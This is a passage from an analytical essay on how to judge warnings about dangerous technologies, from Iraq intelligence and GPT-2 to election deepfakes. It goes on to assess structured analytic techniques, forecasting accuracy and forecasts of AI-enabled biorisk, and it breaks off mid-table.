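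US intelligence analysts also had less evidence than they seemed to. Nearly everything they believed about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings made the evidence look stronger, because repeated reports on one subject look like corroboration even if they all come from the same person.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the Iraq intelligence failure for the CIA, found that analysts had neglected negative evidence and failed to test other explanations. He thought better work would have made them less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. Saddam acted as if he had something to hide, and investigators later concluded that he had wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons and had hoped to restart his programmes once sanctions ended. The analysts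 were therefore partly right about his intent, but they were wrong to infer a capability from it.

In The New York Review of Books, the writer Thomas Powers rejected Jervis's view that this was an honest mistake. He argued that the errors gave the White House the case for war it wanted. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, but it relied heavily on what the analysts said and had no mandate to examine how politicians had used the intelligence. The belief that Iraq was determined to rebuild its nuclear programme goes back to at least 1994, long before that White House took office, so pressure cannot explain where the belief came from. It may help to explain why so few people checked the belief in 2002.

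### Encryption, GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

American officials in the 1980s worried that published encryption code would help the Soviet Union. They were right that the code was powerful, but criminals using it to hide from the police became the larger problem.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American export rules still treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies sold foreign customers versions of their products with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by using a network of ordinary computers to try them. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. In 2015, security researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weakened keys.

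Criminals did adopt encryption on a large scale. In 2020, French and Dutch police got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network with about 60,000 users, and by 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. But encryption also protects banking, shopping and private messages. In 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies, US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

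In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of malicious uses such as fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's warning was mostly wrong about GPT-2 but roughly right about its successors. GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI feared. In late 2019 a Harvard student used it to write roughly 1,000 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, and submitted them to a government website as an experiment. People could not reliably tell them from human comments. But no wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed. Much better models later made such work easier. In 2024 OpenAI reported that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models in covert influence campaigns, though few real people seemed to engage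 with the campaigns. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting influence operations too.

Many people expected a flood of convincing fakes in the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation, including AI-generated content, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. The consultant behind the calls said he had wanted to draw attention to the danger.

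Studies found much less AI misinformation in elections than people had feared. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI and judged that about half were not meant to deceive. For most of the others, they thought someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

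These counts can miss cases because fact-checkers see few private messages and may not recognize machine-written text. Nobody can measure whether a fake changed a few thousand votes. The greater danger may also be chatbots that persuade voters through conversation, without any fake video. In experiments published in December 2025, a short conversation with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect of a typical campaign advertisement. The participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, however, and voters outside an experiment might not.

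### Why a false alarm is hard to prove

If no harm follows a warning, the danger may have been imaginary, the precautions may have worked, or the harm may still come. Better precautions make these explanations harder to tell apart. Suppose a danger has a 40% chance of being real and, if real, a 50% chance of causing harm within a year without precautions. After a harmless year without precautions, the chance that it is real falls to 25%. If precautions would have prevented the harm nine times out of ten, the chance falls only to 39%.

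The "millennium bug" is one example. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared they would fail on January 1, 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics pointed out that some countries had spent much less and fared about as well. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries depended less on computers and had benefited from repairs to shared software. Some faults that people missed did cause harm. In England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong results in a test for Down's syndrome risk.

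OpenAI could make a similar defence in 2024. It said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the election. Some of those requests may have come from people planning to deceive voters, but most could just as well have been jokes. Anyone refused could also have tried a less restrictive image generator. Those were easy to find and still didn't produce many effective fakes, so OpenAI's refusals can explain only part of why there were so few.

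The possibility that harm will come later is the hardest to exclude, because a warning without a date can never be proved wrong. Garthoff notes that analysts in the early Cold War repeatedly placed the worst case about two years ahead, and a believer in the missile gap could have kept postponing the dangerous year in the same way. By 1970 the Soviet Union did have more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, but that didn't vindicate the people who had predicted hundreds for 1961, because American leaders had been making decisions for 1961.

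### What false alarms cost

The estimate on Iraq helped justify a war that killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. Precautions against the misuse of a technology usually cause harm that is harder to see. It falls on users who never got a tool, or who got a weakened one, and they may not know they lost anything.

False alarms also make later warnings less believable. In August 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, the British parliament voted 285 to 272 against military action in Syria. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin soon afterwards. David Cameron, the prime minister, acknowledged in the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. MPs had other reasons for caution, but many plainly remembered being asked to trust the government's intelligence on Iraq.

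Some people also suspect that AI developers profit from frightening the public. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is telling investors that the model is powerful, and rules based on the danger may burden smaller rivals more than the company itself. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity with GPT-2, and the restriction of Mythos Preview revived the argument in 2026.

The missile gap shows why motive is a poor test of whether a warning is true. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a bigger American missile programme, consistently gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. All three had an interest in their answer, but the Army and Navy were much closer to the truth. A better test of a company's warning is how much the company gives up because of it. Turning away paying customers is more convincing than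 issuing a press release, though less so if the company lacks the computing power to serve them anyway.

Defenders of early warnings can fairly argue that a year without a disaster does not refute someone who gave it a 10% chance. OpenAI could add that withholding GPT-2 for nine months had few downsides, was reversible, and gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text. The first argument holds only if forecasters stated their uncertainty beforehand. American analysts could not use it for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, because they had expressed high confidence that Iraq had them.

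The second defence is weaker than it looks. Keeping researchers away from a model for nine months does some harm even if the delay ends on schedule. Two graduate students also released a copy of the full-sized GPT-2 in August 2019, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so for the last part of the delay OpenAI was withholding something anyone could download.

### A record that could settle the question

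That copy also provided a natural experiment. If OpenAI's caution had been preventing serious misuse, some should have appeared once people could get the copy, and more after OpenAI released the original in November. No serious misuse is known to have followed on any scale. The three explanations predict different results for such comparisons.

| Evidence | If precautions prevented the harm | If the danger was imaginary | If the harm is late |
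|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Capable people tried, and the precautions stopped them | Few tried, or they would have failed anyway | Few have tried so far, but the number or their skill is growing |
| Places without the precaution | Harm appears there | No harm appears there | No harm yet |
| After the precaution ends | Harm follows | Nothing changes | Harm follows only when something else improves |
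| A later test of the capability | It works | It does not work | It falls short, but newer versions come closer |

None of these comparisons is decisive alone. A capability may work perfectly in a later test even if nobody wants to use it. Attackers may also move to places that lack a precaution because other places have one. But a developer that wants credit for preventing harm can preserve the evidence. It can record what people were trying to do when its safeguards stopped them, and whether they gave up or went elsewhere. It can also keep the withheld model and have outsiders test it a year later, without safeguards, on the task that caused the alarm.

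Such a test would be an AI company's closest equivalent to the satellites of 1961. It could show that the model never had the ability, just as searchers in Iraq found no stockpiles. If the model did have it, the company would still need to check the records of attempts to learn whether anyone had wanted to use it.

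## Structured analytic techniques and whether they work

The Israeli analysts of 1973 and the American analysts of 2002 both explained away facts that did not fit what they already believed. Intelligence services try to prevent such errors with structured analytic techniques, set procedures that make an analyst's assumptions and reasoning visible so that others can check them. After the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, Congress required American agencies to use these techniques (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, 2018). The agencies have made much less effort to find out whether the techniques work.

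### Three biases

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, defines several habits of thought that the techniques are meant to counter. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks and to play down the rest. For example, an evaluator who expects a model to be harmless may accept the result when the model fails a test once, but demand three more rounds of checking when it succeeds.

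Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgment close to the first important fact or figure one sees. If last year's model gave novices almost no help, an evaluator may assume that this year's gives them only slightly more, even if the new test results justify a much higher estimate.

Groupthink is a group's preference for agreement, which its members usually don't notice. In a meeting the day before a launch, someone with doubts may keep quiet because everyone else seems satisfied, and several others may be quiet for the same reason.

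### Procedures for challenging a judgement

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down their current judgement, list every premise behind it, challenge each one, and keep only those that must be true for the judgement to hold. The US government's handbook of these techniques, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), recommends doing this at the start of a project. One CIA paper that Artner and colleagues reviewed also included the question of whether each assumption had once been right but no longer was. That question might have helped the Israeli analysts, whose belief about Egypt was sound until Sadat changed his plans. An evaluator about to clear a model might be assuming that novices cannot get the materials for an attack and that the safeguards will hold. On checking, the evaluator might find good evidence only for the first assumption.

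Devil's advocacy means building the best possible case against a view that nearly everyone holds. The advocate sets out the main judgement and its assumptions, picks the assumptions that look weakest, checks the evidence behind them for gaps or deception, and then argues for the strongest alternative.

In red-team analysis, people who know an adversary well put themselves in its position. They write down what it wants and fears, what choices it has, and what it would do next. AI red-teamers test what an attacker could get from a model, whereas red-team analysts try to work out what a particular attacker would choose to do. Red-team analysis can counter mirror-imaging, but only if the team knows the adversary well.

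The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for teams about to carry out a plan. Team members imagine that the plan has already failed, privately write down why, then pool their reasons and revise the plan. Evaluators could imagine that it is a year after release and someone has used the model in an attack. Doubters may find it easier to speak when everyone is asked to find fault, and writing privately keeps the most senior person's opinion from anchoring the others.

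### Heuer's method in full

The best-known technique is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed for particularly difficult intelligence problems. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) drew on experiments in cognitive psychology to explain why analysts go wrong. They tend to pick the answer that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. It usually does, because most evidence supports several answers. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps that make the analyst consider all the answers together.

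1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include your own assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but do not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
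4. Refine the matrix. Reword or add hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
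8. Name future observations that would show events taking a different course.

Heuer considered the third step perhaps the most important, because it shows which evidence is diagnostic, meaning that it changes the relative likelihood of the hypotheses. A high temperature, for example, strongly suggests that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Analysts who fill in the matrix often discover that their judgement depends on very few facts.

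Heuer also warned against dropping a hypothesis merely because nothing supports it yet. Analysts often dismiss the idea that an opponent is deceiving them because they see no sign of it, but a good deception leaves few signs. Before writing "there is no evidence that", an analyst should ask whether any evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true. Heuer thought this question would have helped before India's nuclear tests of 1998. If analysts had listed "India is preparing a test and hiding it" as a hypothesis, they would have had to consider whether they could detect hidden preparations.

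### A worked example

Suppose a test shows that a model could help with a serious attack, but six months after its release nobody has reported any misuse. The hypotheses are the five explanations for the lack of reports. ACH works best when hypotheses exclude one another, so each column below stands for the main reason there are no reports.

The company in this invented case has three more pieces of evidence. It has refused 30 accounts that asked for the harmful help. A similar open-weight model without safeguards has been available for four months, also with no reported misuse. When hired testers imitated attackers on the live system, the company's monitors caught 34 of 40 attempts. The scores run from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent), as in later versions of the method.

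| Evidence | Fails in practice | Nobody wants it | Safeguards block it | Too early | Misuse unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model succeeded in the capability test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Six months without reported misuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 accounts asked for the harmful help | 0 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| No reported misuse of the open-weight model | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitors caught 34 of 40 imitation attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
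| **Total of the negative scores** | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The test result and the six quiet months prompted the question, but they fit the explanation in every column equally well, so the analyst removes them in step 4. Someone who cited only those two facts could support whichever explanation they already preferred.

"Fails in practice" ranks first because no evidence counts against it. But little evidence supports it either, and it may be leading only because nobody has looked for evidence against it. The most useful new evidence would come from a trial in which people attempt a realistic but harmless version of the whole task, with the safeguards off. If they succeeded, "fails in practice" would score −2 and drop from first place to joint last. If they failed despite good elicitation, the other four explanations would all become less likely, because they assume that the capability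 works.

The sixth step reveals another weakness. If the analyst discounts the monitoring result because real attackers may be harder to catch than testers, "misuse unseen" loses its only negative score and ties for first place.

### Counting objections or weighing evidence

Heuer suggested that an analyst could also fill each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule can then combine the probabilities in each column with how likely that hypothesis seemed beforehand. This table applies the rule to the three remaining pieces of evidence, again with invented figures, and treats them as independent.

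| | Fails in practice | Nobody wants it | Safeguards block it | Too early | Misuse unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 30 accounts would ask | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no reports about the open-weight model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of monitors catching so many testers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Result if all five began at 20%** | 40% | 4% | 32% | 16% | 8% |
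| **Result if "fails in practice" began at 5%** | 12% | 6% | 47% | 23% | 12% |

The last row assumes that capabilities like this one have nearly always worked outside the test, so the evaluator starts with only a 5% probability that this one does not, and divides the rest equally among the other explanations. The new evidence is the same, but "safeguards block it" is now clearly the most probable explanation. The consistency scores would not change, because ACH has no step that accounts for how common each explanation is to begin with.

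Mandel and colleagues also object to counting only the negative scores. Suppose one hypothesis has four scores of 2 and one of −2, while another has three zeros, a 1 and a −1. Under this rule the second hypothesis wins, although almost nothing supports it. They suggest that the rule may come from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that scientists can refute a universal claim but never prove it. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white". But intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, such as "this country is building a bomb", and one contrary fact seldom settles those.

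Heuer was less mechanical than this. He called the count of minuses a rough ranking and told analysts that they must make the decision themselves rather than take it from the matrix.

### What the experiments found

The most detailed test involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Half received half a day's training in ACH and then used it, while the others worked however they liked. Both groups had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke, and knew the size of each tribe and how common each characteristic was in it. By Bayes' rule, there was a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe and a 31% chance that he belonged to the larger Dengo tribe.

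Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' written work. The two papers count as one experiment because they describe the same 50 people.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Noted all 12 facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
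| Checked how sensitive their conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The analysts who used ACH were more thorough but no better at choosing the right tribe. With groups this small, the true difference in success rates could be as much as about 25 percentage points in either direction. The errors in their probability estimates are more informative. Analysts using ACH were off by 26 points on average, compared with 21 for the others and 33 for random guesses. The interval for this difference runs from 2 points better with ACH to 11 points worse, so ACH is unlikely to have helped much on this task.

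ACH did help the analysts recognize useful evidence. Their ratings of the 12 facts correlated at 0.68 with how much each fact helped to identify the tribe, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But the ACH users who rated the facts most accurately were hardly better at identifying the tribe than the rest.

Neglecting the sizes of the tribes may explain part of this. An analyst who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the sizes would have given the Acanda 36% and the Conda 33%, and so would have chosen the Acanda, who made up only 5% of the population.

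A defender of ACH could object that most of the trained analysts did not follow the method. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as they had been trained to do, and 19 combined evidence for and against. Dhami and colleagues think combining both was better because it wasted less information. The experiment therefore tested ACH as newly trained people use it, which is also what an organization would get from giving its staff half a day of training.

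The task was also much neater than real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that does not help with a simple problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. This is only partly convincing. Heuer designed ACH partly to help people think of explanations they would have missed, but the researchers supplied all four hypotheses and all the evidence, and nearly everyone in both groups could list the four tribes.

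Later experiments used more realistic evidence. In 2019 Martha Whitesmith published a test of the version of ACH that the British government teaches, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. Whitesmith's experiment was small enough that it would probably have missed a moderate benefit.

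Karvetski and Mandel recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence included vague words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether people's judgements were coherent, for example whether they gave similar probabilities in equivalent cases. Those who used analysis of competing hypotheses did no better than those who did not. They also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither explanation as if it favoured one of them.

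In another study that Karvetski and Mandel describe, ACH users treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence. An evaluator could make the same mistake by giving separate rows to three benchmarks that all measure knowledge of virology. If one of them is misleading, the others probably are too.

Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either an introduction to the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or general information about biases (*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*). The students then read about a criminal suspect and chose further questions to investigate. Both groups mostly chose questions that could help clear the suspect, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to correct.

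### Why the reviews disagree

Some earlier results were more favourable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that a 2000 study by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found ACH significantly better than less formal methods. Artner and colleagues add that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of Folker's two experiments but had little effect in the other. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested ACH on 24 people. It reduced confirmation bias only in those with no experience of intelligence work, partly because the experienced people showed less bias to begin with.

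In a 2017 review, Stephen Coulthart concluded that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the studies were small and their results mixed. His review also came before the British, Canadian and law-student experiments, none of which found that ACH made people's judgements more accurate or coherent.

In 2018 Welton Chang and colleagues warned that structured techniques can push analysts from one bias into its opposite, and that splitting a judgement into many small steps can make it less consistent. The tribe experiment supports the warning about consistency. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the scoring rule the same way to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could assess.

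The negative evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests, because David Mandel co-wrote the Canadian study, Chang's critique and both papers on the tribe experiment. But Maegherman's team and Whitesmith reached similar results without him. ACH might still have a modest benefit that nobody has measured well, particularly in helping people think of new explanations.

The evidence on devil's advocacy is also discouraging. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view under attack. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed with a group prompted better thinking than people who had been told to disagree. A company worried about groupthink should look for someone who really doubts its conclusion, as Siman-Tov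 and V. did in Israel, and make sure that decision-makers hear from that person directly.

There is even less evidence about the other procedures. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence that particular techniques reduce the biases they target. The case for the key assumptions check, red-team analysis and the premortem is therefore mostly that they seem sensible, though they also take much less time than a full matrix.

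### Whether the reasoning is easier to review

Defenders of structured techniques can reply that the techniques have aims besides accuracy. Heuer wrote that the matrix leaves an audit trail, so colleagues who dispute a conclusion can find exactly where they disagree. This matters when nobody will know for years whether a judgement was right, as often happens with a latent misuse capability.

The tribe experiment partly tests this claim. Nine of the 25 ACH users (36%) reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so anyone reviewing those matrices would have been checking reasoning that had not produced the conclusion. All of the untrained analysts whose work the researchers could assess reached conclusions that matched their work.

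However, the researchers could make that comparison for all 25 ACH users but only 16 of the 25 others. Because the analysts had written their scores down in matrices, their reasoning was easier to inspect and the mismatches were visible. ACH may therefore cause more inconsistencies while also making them easier to catch, which helps only if someone checks.

The evidence from real intelligence reports is also mixed. Artner and colleagues examined 63 reports, 18 of which used or at least mentioned a structured technique. They judged that reports using the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and generally separated assumptions from judgements more clearly. But most of the reports that presented alternative scenarios did not explain where the scenarios came from, so readers could not check the reasoning behind them. The review did not measure accuracy, and analysts may have chosen the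 techniques for questions that already had several plausible answers.

It is also unclear whether ACH helps colleagues resolve disagreements. In one small study that Dhami and colleagues describe, nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH, and confirmation bias remained in every group. All the groups used ACH, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. A better test would be to plant mistakes in written analyses and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without an ACH matrix.

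### Use in AI evaluation

AI companies already use some similar techniques. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published guidance on assessing the risk that AI models will aid cyberattacks. It recommends that developers state their key assumptions, such as which tools and skills an attack requires, and revise them as new information arrives. It also suggests workshops on how new capabilities could lead to new kinds of attack, and tabletop exercises in which participants work through a simulated incident. These practices resemble the key assumptions check and red-team analysis.

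The guidance reflects discussions among experts at the member companies, which is evidence that they find these methods useful but not that the methods make their judgements more accurate. No participants in the experiments described above judged an AI model, so the case for using structured techniques to do so is an argument by analogy.

A company could run such an experiment with old cases by giving outside reviewers the test results for models released in 2025, without naming the models, and asking how likely criminals were to misuse them for hacking within a year. Half the reviewers would use a matrix and half would not. Investigators now know a good deal about how people misused those models, so the company could score the answers. The experiment would need many reviewers and several models, and some reviewers might guess which models they were judging. For biological weapons there are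 too few known outcomes to score, so an experiment could show only whether the techniques made reviewers more consistent or better at spotting planted mistakes.

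## Forecasts and warning indicators

Reviewers' answers can be scored only if they are definite enough to be wrong. If a reviewer writes that criminals "may well" misuse a model, the forecast will seem right whether or not they do. Intelligence analysts noticed this problem early in the Cold War, and the usual remedy is to state judgements as probabilities.

### What a "serious possibility" meant

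In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board responsible for the estimate. They had agreed on the wording, but the odds they gave ranged from 20% to 80%.

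People agree more on the meaning of some probability phrases than others. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. Nine in ten analysts put "probably" within ten percentage points of 75%, but only half came within ten points of the most common answer for "serious possibility". The policy officials generally read lower probabilities into the phrases than the analysts did, so the people who had to act on a warning could take it less seriously than the analysts intended.

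The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, now assigns a probability range to each of seven standard terms. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, defines some of these terms differently from how Wark's analysts understood them.

| Phrase | Most analysts in Wark's survey | ODNI's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 80–100% | 95–99% |
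| Likely | 60–80% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 10–30% | 20–45% |
| Almost no chance | Not asked | 1–5% |

An analyst who follows the standard can call something "unlikely" and mean 40%, while a reader who hasn't seen its definitions may take it to mean 20%. Stating the probability as a number avoids this misunderstanding.

Numerical probabilities matter even more when forecasting catastrophes. "Almost no chance" covers both a 1% risk and a 5% risk, although the second is five times the first, and a yearly risk of 0.3% is below the lowest value on the scale of verbal probabilities.

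Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", complained that figures gave language a bogus precision. An analyst who writes 37% may indeed have no reason to prefer it to 30%, but a vague phrase hides the uncertainty without reducing it. ODNI's standard partly answers the objection by separating likelihood from confidence, which is how good the analyst thinks the evidence is. An evaluator might put the chance of a certain misuse at 5% and add, in a separate sentence, that confidence is low because the figure depends on one small trial.

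### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. Of all the events given a 30% chance, about 30% should occur. The Brier score measures how far a single forecast was from what happened:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in January 2026 an evaluator gave a 30% chance that Google would report, by the end of June, a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Google did so in May, so the forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. A forecast of 70% would have scored 0.09, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 whether or not Google reported such an exploit.

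One bad Brier score (lower is better) proves little, since events with a 30% chance still happen three times in ten. The average over many forecasts is more informative, and evaluators can expect the best average by reporting what they believe. An evaluator who believes the chance is 30% can expect an average of 0.21 by reporting 30%, but 0.25 by reporting 10% or 50%.

A useful forecaster is well calibrated and also discriminates, giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. If 40% of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

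Intelligence agencies seldom score their forecasts, but one Canadian unit recorded numerical probabilities in its internal drafts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of the unit's forecasts about the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases.

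These results are much better than the record of surprise attacks would suggest, though the researchers had to leave out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers because they were too vague to be scored as right or wrong. When Mandel and Barnes filled in neutral values for the vague outcomes, the average score rose only to 0.090. A follow-up covering 2,013 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for the idea that easy questions explain the good scores. The analysts did as well on their reports' key judgements as on the rest.

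The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes used a formula to push every forecast towards 0% or 100%, which cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They had fitted the formula to the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones.

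### Training, correcting and averaging

Training can make people slightly better at forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, the American intelligence agencies sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments, with questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or none. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%, which would lower an average score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19. The improvement lasted through all four years, whereas the experiments on competing hypotheses found no comparable gain from half a day's training. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the project's forecasters and 199 events, found that working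 in teams was also associated with greater accuracy.

Part of the training taught people to start from a base rate, which is how often something happens in comparable cases. Chang and colleagues apply this to Iraq. When the United States invaded in 2003, about 13% of the world's countries and about 17% of Middle Eastern countries had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, so the probability that it had such weapons should have been well above 17%. But analysts who started from 17% would have had to explain what evidence justified raising their estimate to near certainty.

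Organizations can also improve analysts' probabilities after they are given. In the experiment in which British analysts had to identify a captured man's tribe, exactly one of the four answers had to be right, so each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100%. Mandel and colleagues found that the totals averaged 154% among analysts working as they liked and 177% among those using competing hypotheses. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so subtracting five points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15.

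Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging the answers of just three analysts achieved most of the gain from averaging all 50.

Part of this improvement arose simply because averaging pulls scattered answers towards 25%. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by only 13.5 points, slightly better than the typical analyst after correction. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated numbers, but it didn't help put the tribes in the right order, as averaging the analysts' answers did. The analysts' judgements therefore contained some real information that individual mistakes had obscured.

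An AI company could do the same with little effort. Three evaluators could each estimate the probabilities of the possible explanations for a lack of reported misuse. The company could then adjust each evaluator's estimates to add up to 100% and average them across the three. As in a premortem, the evaluators should write down their figures privately before they talk.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe

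None of this helps much with the gravest harms, which may never happen during a forecaster's career. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a certain catastrophe at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of a decade without the catastrophe is 97% by the first estimate and 86% by the second, so such a decade would barely favour the first expert. It would take nearly 250 years without the catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to one. As long as the catastrophe hasn't happened, a forecaster who says the risk is zero will get the best Brier score.

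The correction that worked for the Canadian analysts could also be dangerous here. It would turn a 10% forecast into 0.8%, and a 0.3% forecast into about one in 350,000. A simpler scale that Mandel and Barnes suggested for everyday use turns 10% into zero. Some reduction might be right, since people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022). But nobody has enough scored forecasts of catastrophes to know how large the reduction should be.

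Forecasters can answer questions about events that would come before a catastrophe, instead of forecasting the catastrophe itself. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Chris Adams says forecasts of quantities in the middle of their range are more useful than yes-or-no forecasts of rare events. For AI misuse, a company could ask how many novices will succeed in the next laboratory trial, or when a downloadable model will match today's best model on a virology test. The answers arrive within a year or two, and a forecaster who is consistently wrong about them deserves less trust on the risk of catastrophe.

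### What experts forecast about biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first outright and then under various assumptions.

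| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
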